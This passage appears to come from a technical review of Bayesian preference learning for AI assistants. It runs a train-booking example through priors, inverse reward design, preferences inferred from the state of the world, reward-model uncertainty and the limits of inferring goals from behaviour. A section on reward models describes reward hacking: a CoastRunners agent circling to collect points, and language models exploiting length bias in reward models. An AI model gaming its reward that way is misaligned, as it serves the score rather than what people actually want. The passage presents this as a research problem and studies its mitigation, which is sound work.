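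Their system learns from other users' complete profiles, which list what each user wants on every criterion, such as detail or tone. One version uses linear regression and another uses a mixture of types, as Chajewska and Koller did. The system asks a new user five questions and predicts the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about. Across medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems, its answers scored 80.8% for agreement with users' preferences. A language model trained to ask questions through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, scored 68.5%. The improvement came from learning how preferences go together, since the regression had only about 12,000 parameters and the language model had 8 billion.

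The test problems were new to the system, so this is better evidence about uncovered situations than most studies provide. But a program simulated the users. Bose and colleagues also removed any criterion that fewer than three users cared about, to keep the statistics reliable, so the score doesn't show how the system would treat someone with a very rare preference.

*When Personalization Meets Reality*, a 2025 study, compared several kinds of reward model (a model trained to score answers by predicted human preference). One atypical user in its data agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, so predicting the opposite of the majority's choice would have been more accurate than following it. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate model for each user succeeded. A personalised model, which learns partly from other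 users, succeeded only in part, although it was the most accurate on average in all three datasets.

Averages can easily hide such a user. If a model predicts nine users' choices with 75% accuracy and a tenth user's with 35%, the average is still 71%. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports average accuracy over users, but to protect unusual users, it gives extra weight during training to those whose preferences are hard to learn. Its model represents each person's preferences as a weighted combination of two base reward functions learned from many people. This lets the model adapt quickly, but it can't represent a preference that neither base function contains.

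A reward model can also start from a formally neutral prior. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a model that reads a few examples of someone's choices and then predicts others. Their prior treats every probability of preferring one answer to another as equally likely. They proved that the training formula is at its best when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of

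(1 + N/λ) ÷ (2 + N/λ)

where N is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the prior. With λ at 1, this is 67% after one example and 94% after sixteen. On a standard test called RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the model saw more examples.

Other people's preferences still influence the model when it uses the uniform prior. Someone's choices about cooking advice can affect a prediction about medical advice only if the model has learned which examples matter for which new cases, and it learned this from other people's comparisons.

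### Asking a language model for the prior

A new service may have no population data. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model's estimates instead. In one test, the model gets a short profile of a Swiss traveller, including details such as age, income and reason for travel. It estimates how many francs the traveller would pay to save an hour, and how much extra they would pay to take an ordinary train rather than the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train, if both had the same travel time and fare. The second estimate serves the same purpose as c.

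A formula converts each answer into a weight in the utility function:

weight on a minute = −k × (francs per hour ÷ 60)

where k is the weight on one franc. If the language model says 30 francs an hour, a minute costs the traveller as much utility as half a franc. These weights become the averages of a bell-curve prior, and the system updates them as the traveller makes choices.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 people held out from each. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, its accuracy was 5 to 40 percentage points higher with the language model's prior than with a prior centred on zero. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, the language model's prior did as well as a population prior built from a survey of between about 6 and 40 people. On accuracy alone, it matched a survey of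 about six people at most on all but one dataset.

This is useful when there is no other information, but a small survey soon does better. All seven datasets are also public, so the language model's training data may have included analyses of them, which wouldn't exist for an entirely new option.

The language model's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, but had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold to make them useful. A range of £40 to £50 for c, for example, would become −£35 to £125, which includes both values that favour booking the night train and values that count against it. Asking the same question repeatedly didn't help, because the variation between answers came from randomness in how the model generates text. The researchers therefore set the width of the prior themselves.

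On most of the datasets, a prior that the language model produced from the task description alone worked almost as well as one that also used information about the person. The model was therefore mostly describing the typical traveller. Like a population average, such a prior can fit atypical travellers poorly, and it comes without a list of the people it is based on.

### A written objective as evidence

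Sometimes nobody needs to guess the decision maker's goals from choices, because someone has written them down. Suppose the company wrote this objective for its booking assistant:

score = − price − £15 × hours

The objective doesn't cover sleeping aboard. An assistant that takes it literally sets c to zero, scores the night train £40 below the day train and books the day train. But the company may have tested the objective only on day trains and never considered sleeping aboard.

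Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, and only for the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in those environments. Let G(written, true) be the average true reward from the behaviour that a written reward function produces in the training environment. Then

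P(written | true) = exp(β × G(written, true)) ÷ sum of exp(β × G(other, true)) over every reward function the designer could have written

and Bayes' theorem gives

P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true) × P(true)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions.

If the training environment contains no beds, c drops out of every G, just as it dropped out of the likelihood for the 40 daytime trains. The zero in the company's objective is therefore not evidence that beds have no value. It would be informative if the company had tested the objective on routes with night trains and kept it unchanged.

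Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer wanted the robot to reach the target quickly and stay off the grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design treated the value of lava as unknown, and a cautious planner then kept the robot away from it.

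In a second test, the robot had two sensors whose terrain readings always matched during training, so the written reward couldn't show which one mattered. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot that followed the written reward literally could go to the lava, while the inverse-design robot went to a target that both sensors identified. A record in which every fast train is also new has the same ambiguity, since it can't show whether speed or newness mattered. The inverse-design robot handled the ambiguity by keeping both explanations open.

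These robots had a separate input for lava, which a designer who forgot about lava would probably not have provided. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also described each square by 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, the results were about as good as before. When the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design used the classified terrain instead of the original numbers, which made it harder to infer a suitable reward and the uncertainty about it.

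### What the caution is measured against

The robot avoided the lava because its planner assumed the worst of the rewards that inverse reward design left plausible. Inverse reward design doesn't by itself keep the robot out, because a robot that averaged over all the possible rewards would act as though the average were certain, and a prior centred on zero would make lava seem harmless.

A worst-case rule needs a reference point, and changing it can change which option the rule picks. Suppose an hour is worth £15 and c could be anywhere from −£50 to £120. The night train is then between £90 worse and £80 better than the day train. If the assistant scores the day train as zero, the night train's worst case is −£90, so it books the day train. If it scores the night train as zero, the day train's worst case is −£80, so it books the night train. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference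 points and got the best results with the average behaviour in training, which here would favour the day train. They attribute this result to how similar their training and test maps were, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

They also note that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The method fails if the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward. It also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, but a designer who dislikes night trains may leave them out every time.

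Later work adds more evidence of the same kind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them as observations of one true reward. A company could write one objective for commuter lines and another for overnight routes, and the second would be evidence about c. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same model and requires only that the system has a prior over the true rewards and can approximately update it, so the system still needs a prior for features that no training environment contained.

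The idea also applies to rewards that nobody wrote by hand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's true reward as unknown and the reward that a system pursues as an approximation to it. It describes the common practice of training a neural network to predict human choices and deriving a reward from its predictions. By the logic of inverse reward design, that reward is much stronger evidence about the kinds of options people compared than about anything else.

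Inverse reward design can correct a designer's oversights, but even a perfect inference recovers only what the designer wanted, which may differ from what the user wants. If the company earns commission on hotel rooms, an assistant that correctly inferred the company's goals might steer the traveller away from night trains.

### Preferences in the state of the world

People also leave evidence of what they want in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

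To turn this into a calculation, the robot considers what Alice might have done before it arrived:

P(present state | preferences) = sum of P(sequence of past actions | preferences) over every sequence that ends in the present state

The method then looks for preferences that make the present state probable, and can include a prior over them. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains why this works in terms of effort. A vase stays intact only if people avoid it, so an intact vase is evidence that they want it intact. Dust on the vase reveals little about their preferences, because it collects whatever they want.

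Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room. The chance that it survives 20 crossings is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the robot started with a 50% belief that Alice cares, and a careful person never breaks the vase, then finding it intact after 20 crossings should make the robot 89% sure that she cares. If the vase instead stands in a corner where a careless person has only a 0.1% chance of breaking it per crossing, it would survive 20 crossings 98% of the time, and finding it intact would raise the robot's belief only from 50% to 50.5%.

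Shah and colleagues found this weakness in their own experiments. Their robot avoided a vase on Alice's usual route but broke one far from it. Alice would never have gone near the distant vase, so its survival was not evidence that she had chosen to protect it. Simpler robots that avoided changing things broke neither vase.

Those simpler robots failed in other ways. One was penalised for any difference from the room's initial state, so it immediately broke a moving toy train to keep the train in the same place. In another room, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. Shah and colleagues' robot noticed that one battery was missing and the train still worked, inferred that Alice wanted the train running, and replaced its battery. The robot also picked apples without being told to, after seeing some in a basket near the trees.

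The inference depends on what the robot assumes about the past. The robot broke the distant vase when it knew where Alice had started, but avoided the vase when it treated every starting point as equally likely. Some of those starting points would have taken her past the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she had avoided breaking it. The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice had been acting. If she had picked two apples in a few minutes, she probably wanted apples, but if she had been there all day, she can't have wanted them much. Overestimating the time made the robot worse at such tasks, though it still learned what to leave alone.

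All these rooms were small grids, and the robot knew exactly how they worked and which features might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these assumptions by training neural networks to pick out features and infer the actions that led to a given state. In simulated physical environments, the system learned to reproduce a particular skill from a single state. That state came from someone performing the skill as well as possible, so it gave much clearer evidence than the state of an ordinary living room would.

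*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets the state of the world as a choice from all the states that people could have brought about. A spotless carpet, for example, suggests that people have chosen not to walk on it. The state is therefore another kind of record, and interpreting it also requires knowing which options were available. If the carpet was laid yesterday, it may be spotless because people have had little chance to walk on it.

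People can also live with things they don't want. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that a robot that learns from a messy room will not infer that its owner values tidiness, even if the owner has just asked it to clean. Their robot added the inferred preferences to the stated ones, using a weight they chose, but they say it would be better for the robot to point out the conflict and ask. The method can also miss preferences that took no effort to satisfy. For example, it wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the air, because they didn't put it there.

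The state of the world usually reflects several people's preferences. The vase may belong to Alice's partner, and her landlord may have chosen the carpet. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people who have different goals but all want to keep certain things intact. That could separate a general dislike of broken vases from one resident's errands, but a preference that only Alice holds would be harder to detect. Similarly, the traveller's 40 daytime trains could mislead the assistant about the traveller's own preferences if an employer paid for them and allowed nothing else.

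## What goes wrong when learned preferences are extrapolated?

A booking assistant with a well-supported prior can still make bad choices for the traveller. It can err by booking whichever train scores highest, or by inferring the wrong reasons for the traveller's past choices. The traveller's answers to questions may also poorly predict what they do at the station, and on some matters they may not have a preference yet.

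### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten trains are equally good for the traveller, but the assistant's score for each one has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The assistant books the train with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of ten errors averages about 1.5. With 100 trains it averages about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2. So the more trains the assistant compares, the more it overestimates the one it books.

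The assistant tends to choose unfamiliar options because their scores have the largest errors. Suppose it compares a day train, which it scores exactly, with ten sleeper services that are each worth the same to the traveller as the day train. If its scores for the sleepers have independent errors with a standard deviation of £20, it books a sleeper unless all ten errors are negative, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. On average it overrates its choice by about £31.

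Errors that all the sleepers share do less harm. The assistant's formula uses one number, c, for the value of sleeping aboard any night train, so an error in c shifts all ten scores together. If c is the only source of error, the assistant books a sleeper half the time and overrates the ones it books by about £16 on average, however many sleepers it compares.

Averaging over a correct prior removes the bias. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, then

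posterior average = m + τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²) × (score − m)

where m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. When all the trains are equally good, τ is zero, so every train gets the same value, m. If τ and σ are both 1, the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.5 above m, but the winning train is really worth only about 1.8 above m. The formula halves the 3.5 and gets the right answer.

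The posterior average already reflects everything the assistant knows about a train. The assistant uses the same information to pick the winner, so it learns nothing new when a train wins and has no further reason to lower that train's score.

If the prior is wrong, some of the bias remains. An assistant that assumed τ was 2 would multiply the excess by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect 2.8 from a train worth 1.8. The size of the disappointment therefore measures how wrong the prior is. The assistant can find the mistake for familiar trains by checking its predictions against later choices, but in a situation the record does not cover, it finds out only after booking.

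### Reward models and long answers

The same bias affects AI assistants. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the exponential likelihood formula from the booking example, which is called the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This training searches through an enormous number of possible answers and finds ones that the reward model overrates as well as ones that are good. Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

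The problem is older than reward models. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an AI system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system never finished the course, because it found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. The game's designers had written the score themselves, but in 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues showed that learned reward models have the same weakness, and that pushing their scores too high makes answers worse.

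Reward hacking remained a problem in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to bad extrapolation. People's choices are noisy, and a reward model can learn superficial habits from them, such as favouring long answers, and then apply those habits to answers unlike any that people compared.

They tested this on comparisons in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. A standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length. The model picked the better answer in only 33.6% of these comparisons, which is worse than chance, compared with 76.4% of easy ones.

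Duan and colleagues' own reward model adds up many factors, none of which can lower the score. Its prior pushes most of the factors and their weights towards zero, so that only a few affect any one answer. This reduced the correlation with length to 0.123, although the model had been given no information that length was misleading. They also ran a best-of-N test, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As the selected answers moved further from what the language model would normally write, the standard model's scores diverged from a "gold" reward that stood in for true preferences, while the new model's scores continued to track it.

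This supports the Bayesian reply, since a better prior did reduce the harm. There is less evidence from real people. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, one from a language model trained with the new reward model and one from the original. On average they preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%, but one expert preferred the original 42% of the time and the other only 20%. A prior that favours few factors also can't distinguish a misleading factor from a genuine one if both fit people's choices equally well. Some other methods lower the score of any answer for which the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

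### Mistaking a temptation for a preference

The likelihood formula for the traveller's choices assumes that mistakes are random. People's mistakes often follow a pattern, and a system that treats the pattern as noise can learn the wrong preferences.

Impatience can reverse a person's preferences as rewards get closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after d days counts for 1 ÷ (1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those amounts count as $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

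Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that allows for this bias and for false beliefs when it infers preferences. In one example, a simulated diner eats at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on a third. A system that treats mistakes as random infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. Their system gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, because the diner may have given in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop on the other two outings.

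Both explanations fit the three outings, but they can lead to different lunch orders for next week, when no doughnut shop is in sight. Evans and colleagues also mention a person who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

The booking assistant could make the same mistake, because the 40 choices fit equally well whether the traveller would always pay £12 to £30 to save an hour or would pay that much only in a hurry. Suppose they bought all 40 tickets at the station in a hurry, and that hurrying doubles what they will pay. When not in a hurry, they would pay only £6 to £15 to save an hour. For a trip planned calmly a month ahead, the night train would then be the better booking once c exceeded an amount between £4 and £40, instead of between £28 and £100.

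Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given limit, and concluded that very small departures can lead to very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these errors matter less for a system that only imitates someone, since it can use a false account of their goals as long as the imitation is good. An assistant that must serve the same goals in new circumstances can't rely on a false account in this way.

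### Why behaviour doesn't separate goals from mistakes

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which mistakes a diner might make. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a system could learn without such a list. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The person's behaviour is then

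π = p(R)

Even if an observer knows a person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, every reward function R still fits it. For any R, we can define a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Watching the person in more environments therefore doesn't resolve this ambiguity, although it helps with some others in inverse reinforcement learning.

A natural response is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can output it. They argue that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For the booking assistant, they would look like this:

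| The traveller's goal | How the traveller chooses | What would serve that goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fast journeys | Picks the best train | A cheap, fast train |
| None | Follows a fixed habit | Any train |
| To do exactly what the traveller does | Picks the best train | Whatever the traveller would have taken |
| Expensive, slow journeys | Picks the worst train | An expensive, slow train |

The argument for the two middle rows is short. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits. Applying the planner to the reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into a fixed habit with no goal, or into a goal of doing whatever π does. If K is the length of the shortest program, then

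K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where c here is the length of those few instructions.

The bottom row comes from reversing both the goals and the planner. Someone who wants the opposite of what we thought, and who always does the opposite of what would achieve it, behaves exactly as before. We can see this in the likelihood formula, where β measures how reliably a person picks the best option:

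exp(β × utility) = exp((−β) × (−utility))

Researchers normally assume that β is positive, which rules out a traveller who prefers slow, expensive trains but always chooses against that preference. The 40 recorded choices provide no evidence for that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person's goals and mistakes would be much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias and its size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views about which choices are irrational also differ between cultures and people, and one person's views can change over time.

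### Can anything separate them?

The conjecture is the easier part to attack. Human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible account of someone's goals may be long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, since they start from the behaviour and add something to it. The argument may also prove too much, because a "law of physics" that lists everything that ever happens would fit all the evidence, yet physicists still find it useful to prefer simple theories.

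Physicists, however, mostly want to predict events. An assistant that only had to predict the traveller's behaviour could likewise use any explanation that predicts it correctly, but one that acts for the traveller has to know which parts of the behaviour to support and which to correct.

Reversed goals are also hard to rule out by simplicity alone, because which explanation is simplest can depend on the programming language used to write it. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. If the reversal took ten extra bits in one language, reversed goals would be about 1,000 times less probable. In a different language, the reversed version could be the shorter one, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

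Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People share some of these assumptions. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the diner's route after earlier trips had suggested a preference for the café. When the diner ended up with a doughnut, people rated temptation the best explanation and didn't seriously consider that the diner might hate both places and be bad at avoiding them.

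Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save time and mental effort. A system's prior could favour explanations in which people think for a limited time and then do the best they can. The system would then treat a slow, careful decision as stronger evidence of what someone wants than a hasty one. It would also give a low probability to explanations in which people act against their own goals, because working out the best option and then choosing the worst saves no effort. Tan and colleagues say only that this may avoid the problem, and people's behaviour alone can't confirm the assumption.

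*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the difficulty in terms of information. Goals and planner together contain more information than behaviour does:

H(R, p) > H(π)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It adds that anyone who knew both a person's planner and their behaviour could work out their goals. This can't be true of every planner, since one that ignores goals reveals nothing about them. For ordinary people, though, it suggests that the assistant could learn a lot from research on how people choose when their goals are already clear, such as in games with cash prizes.

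### When more questions make predictions worse

The assistant could also ask the traveller directly about their preferences. But people may answer a long series of similar questions differently from how they make a real decision.

*The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) argues that each extra question provides information but also gives people practice at the task. With practice, people develop shortcuts that suit the questionnaire but may not match how they decide elsewhere.

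In the first study, 300 people made 32 choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The amounts and delays were hidden in boxes on a screen, which people opened with a mouse. They opened an average of 8.9 boxes for the first question and 4.9 for the last. They also increasingly compared the two amounts or the two delays, instead of considering each offer as a whole. Half began with delays in days and half with the same delays in hours. People made less patient choices when they saw hours, and their comparisons of delays increased more over the first 16 questions.

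Li and colleagues then checked how well people's answers predicted other behaviour. After each question, they re-estimated the person's preferences from all the answers so far. The first three rows of this table use an estimate of long-run patience from a 20-question survey, and the last two use 20 choices between laptops.

| What the answers had to predict | People | Questions needed for the best prediction | Effect of further questions |
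|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a different survey about money now or later | 1,308 | 9 | Worse predictions |
| Self-reported behaviour with costs or benefits over time | 1,308 | 6 | No clear change |
| Credit scores | 417 | 7 | No clear change |
| A choice of laptop after the survey | 70, shared with the row below | 6 | Worse predictions |
| A choice of laptop before the survey | 70, shared with the row above | 3 | Worse predictions |

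In the laptop study, eye-tracking cameras showed that people looked at 77% of the information for the first question and 61% for the last, and came to concentrate on fewer features. After six questions, the model assigned an average probability of 69% to the laptop that people later chose, compared with about 17% for a random guess among the six on offer. The change in what people looked at accounted for part of the later decline.

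There is stronger evidence that extra questions eventually stop helping than that they make predictions worse. Predictions became significantly worse only when the target was another choice task. Predictions of credit scores and everyday behaviour stopped improving but did not get significantly worse. The money survey also adapted to each person and asked harder questions as it went on, which could have made the later answers less accurate. The laptop survey avoided this by asking everyone the same questions, but it had only 70 participants.

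An illustration shows how the harm can arise. Suppose the assistant asks what the traveller would pay to save an hour. Each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of £6, and each new question also moves the answers 50p further from what the traveller would pay in practice. The average of n answers then has a typical error, in pounds, of

√(36 ÷ n + ((n − 1) ÷ 4)²)

The error in the estimate is £6.00 after one question, £2.70 after seven and £4.90 after twenty. But an assistant that treats all the errors as random calculates a standard deviation of only £1.30 after twenty questions, so between the seventh and twentieth questions it becomes more confident while its estimate gets worse.

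Li and colleagues suggest asking fewer but more informative questions, adding breaks, changing the format and combining several methods. They also recommend estimating preferences from the first few answers, then from more, to find where predictions stop improving. Checking those predictions requires some real behaviour, which is missing in a situation the record does not cover.

They point out that shortcuts can also help when real decisions are repetitive. A shopper may at first weigh up every organic product and later settle on a rule, such as buying organic if it costs less than 50% more. The traveller's 40 bookings may have produced a similar rule for day trains. The assistant could use that rule to predict another day-train booking, but the traveller might weigh up a first night train from scratch.

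### Preferences that people make as they choose

Someone who has never taken a night train may have no existing opinion of them for an assistant to find. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options in several ways, such as by comfort, cost and environmental impact, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decides.

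How people weigh their reasons depends on the context. Someone who has just paid a large hotel bill may think of the night train as a saving, while someone who slept badly last night may think only of the bunk. Both could book differently a week later without having learned anything about trains. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend modelling people's reasons, because a list of past choices doesn't show why a person made them or which reasons would apply to something new.

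The experience itself can also change what someone values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know beforehand what it is like and it changes their preferences. Having a child is the best-known example. Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility covers someone who gradually discovers a fixed utility function, but a transformative experience replaces that function. Tastes can also drift without a dramatic event, as they apparently did among the British households in the food study.

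A night on a train is rarely transformative, but a regular habit could change the traveller a little. Suppose an hour is worth £15, so the night train is the better booking if c, the value the traveller places on sleeping aboard, is above £40. That value is now −£10, but would be £60 after a month of sleeper journeys. The traveller will go on preferring day trains if the assistant books them, but will come to prefer night trains if it books those instead. Because the traveller would end up approving of either policy, more accurate prediction would not help the assistant choose between them.

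### Forced to choose

People can also have incomplete preferences, neither preferring one option to another nor considering them equally good. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were equally good to that person, a small improvement to either, such as a slightly higher income, would settle the choice, but for many people it would not. Tan and colleagues cite experiments that found people do have incomplete preferences.

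Most surveys don't let people say that they can't compare two options. Developers of language models, for example, usually ask people to pick the better of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that forcing a choice between incomparable options makes a person look irrational to the system that learns from the choices. The person may choose at random, and so choose differently when asked again. A system that assumes a single utility function can only treat the reversal as a mistake.

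Suppose the traveller scores a private cabin on the night train 9 for comfort and 4 for economy, and a seat on the day train 5 for comfort and 9 for economy. When forced to choose, they give comfort a weight of t and economy a weight of 1 − t. The cabin wins if

9t + 4(1 − t) > 5t + 9(1 − t)

which means that t must be above 5/9. If the traveller has no settled weight, and t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, they choose the cabin 44% of the time.

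A learner that gives comfort and economy equal weights scores the cabin at 6.5 and the seat at 7. It has to assume that the traveller makes a lot of mistakes to explain why they so often pick the cabin. Now the railway adds a better seat, which scores 5.5 for comfort and 9.5 for economy. The traveller will always choose it over the old seat, because it is better in both respects. But the difference in the learner's scores is again 0.5, so the learner applies the error rate it learned from hard choices to this easy one and predicts that the traveller will choose the better seat only 56% of the time.

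Forcing choices can also affect whether an assistant consults the traveller at all. Benavoli and colleagues show that an assistant that is unsure what a person wants always does best by leaving the decision to them, provided the person is fully rational and asking has no downside. If the person seems to make mistakes, the assistant may do better to decide alone. Forced choices can make someone with sound judgement seem to make mistakes, which gives the assistant a false reason to ignore them.

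They propose letting people decline to choose, and then learning several utility functions instead of one. In a simulated example, their system recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the person could select more than one option. They add that one utility function is enough when someone can't choose because two options are almost identical, as long as the system allows for differences too small for the person to notice.

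### What is the prior about?

The assistant's prior for c, the value of sleeping aboard, makes sense if c has a definite value that the assistant doesn't know. But c could be the most the traveller would pay for a bed if they had to decide tonight, what they would think the next morning it had been worth, or what they would pay after a month of sleeper journeys, and these amounts can all differ. A survey of regular passengers is evidence about the last, while a traveller's answer before any trip is closer to the first. An analyst has to decide which amount the assistant should predict before asking whether its prior is too high or too wide.

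That decision depends partly on what the assistant is for. Tan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should not target individual preferences, because these change over time and conflict between contexts. They think it should instead follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on. But they accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another. Booking a train usually qualifies, since most people will decide how much they would pay to save an hour or get a bed.

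If the traveller can't put a price on a bed, no bell curve for c describes their preferences, however wide. The width represents uncertainty about a value that exists, and it shrinks as the assistant sees more choices. A traveller with incomplete preferences could keep alternating between cabins and seats for years. An assistant that treated each reversal as a random mistake would average them out and become almost certain of a value the traveller never had.

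## Does measured uncertainty grow where the record stops?

A traveller may know exactly what a bed is worth to them but never have told the assistant. The assistant should then be less sure how much the traveller would value a night train than another day train, but several common ways of calculating uncertainty don't guarantee this.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

Suppose the assistant predicts a 50% chance that the traveller will take one train over another. If both are day trains that the traveller likes equally, every plausible utility function gives each a 50% chance, and the uncertainty comes from noise in the traveller's choices. If one is a night train, half of the plausible utility functions might predict that the traveller will certainly take it, and the other half that they certainly won't. This uncertainty comes from a lack of data and is called epistemic uncertainty.

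*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, gives a standard formula for separating the two. If p is the probability of a choice under one utility function, then

total variance = variance of p across utility functions + average of p × (1 − p)

where the variance of p measures epistemic uncertainty and the average of p × (1 − p) measures noise. For the day trains the sum is 0 + 0.25, and for the night train it is 0.25 + 0. Questions about night trains could shrink the total for the night train, but no number of questions would shrink it for the day trains.

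A gap in the record should, by itself, raise only epistemic uncertainty. Noise comes from how the traveller chooses, which doesn't depend on what the record covers. The traveller might choose more erratically among night trains, but until the assistant knows whether they do, that possibility is also epistemic uncertainty.

Measured uncertainty rises for a new option only if the utility functions that fit the record disagree about that option, which depends on the prior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an example with only two possible hypotheses, which make different predictions everywhere. Once the data single out one of them, the uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far from the data.

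The booking assistant would have this problem if its prior allowed only two kinds of traveller: one who values an hour at £15 and a bed at nothing, and one who values an hour at £40 and a bed at £100. The traveller in the record refused to pay £30 to save an hour, which rules out the second kind. Even with exact arithmetic, the assistant would then be certain that a bed is worth nothing to this traveller, although no recorded choice involved a bed.

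D'Angelo and Henning found that uncertainty may not grow away from the data even in neural networks, which allow far more than two hypotheses. A very wide network behaves like a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's design. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty returns to its starting level away from the data. With the kernels of several common network designs, uncertainty did not track where the data lay, even with the exact posterior.

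### Training several models

Exact calculation is impossible for a large reward model. A bell-curve posterior over a billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, would need a table of 10¹⁸ variances and correlations. Developers therefore use approximations, most often an ensemble. They train several models on the same choices from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different random samples of the choices. The average score is the prediction, and the spread measures epistemic uncertainty:

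u = √(sum of (each model's score − average score)² ÷ (K − 1))

where K is the number of models.

The spread of different models' scores can be meaningless unless the scores share a zero point. Suppose three models score two answers at 1 and 2, at 5 and 6, and at −3 and −2. All three score the second answer 1 point higher, but each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 4. Training on choices doesn't give the models a shared zero point, because choices depend only on differences between scores. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each model's scores centred around zero.

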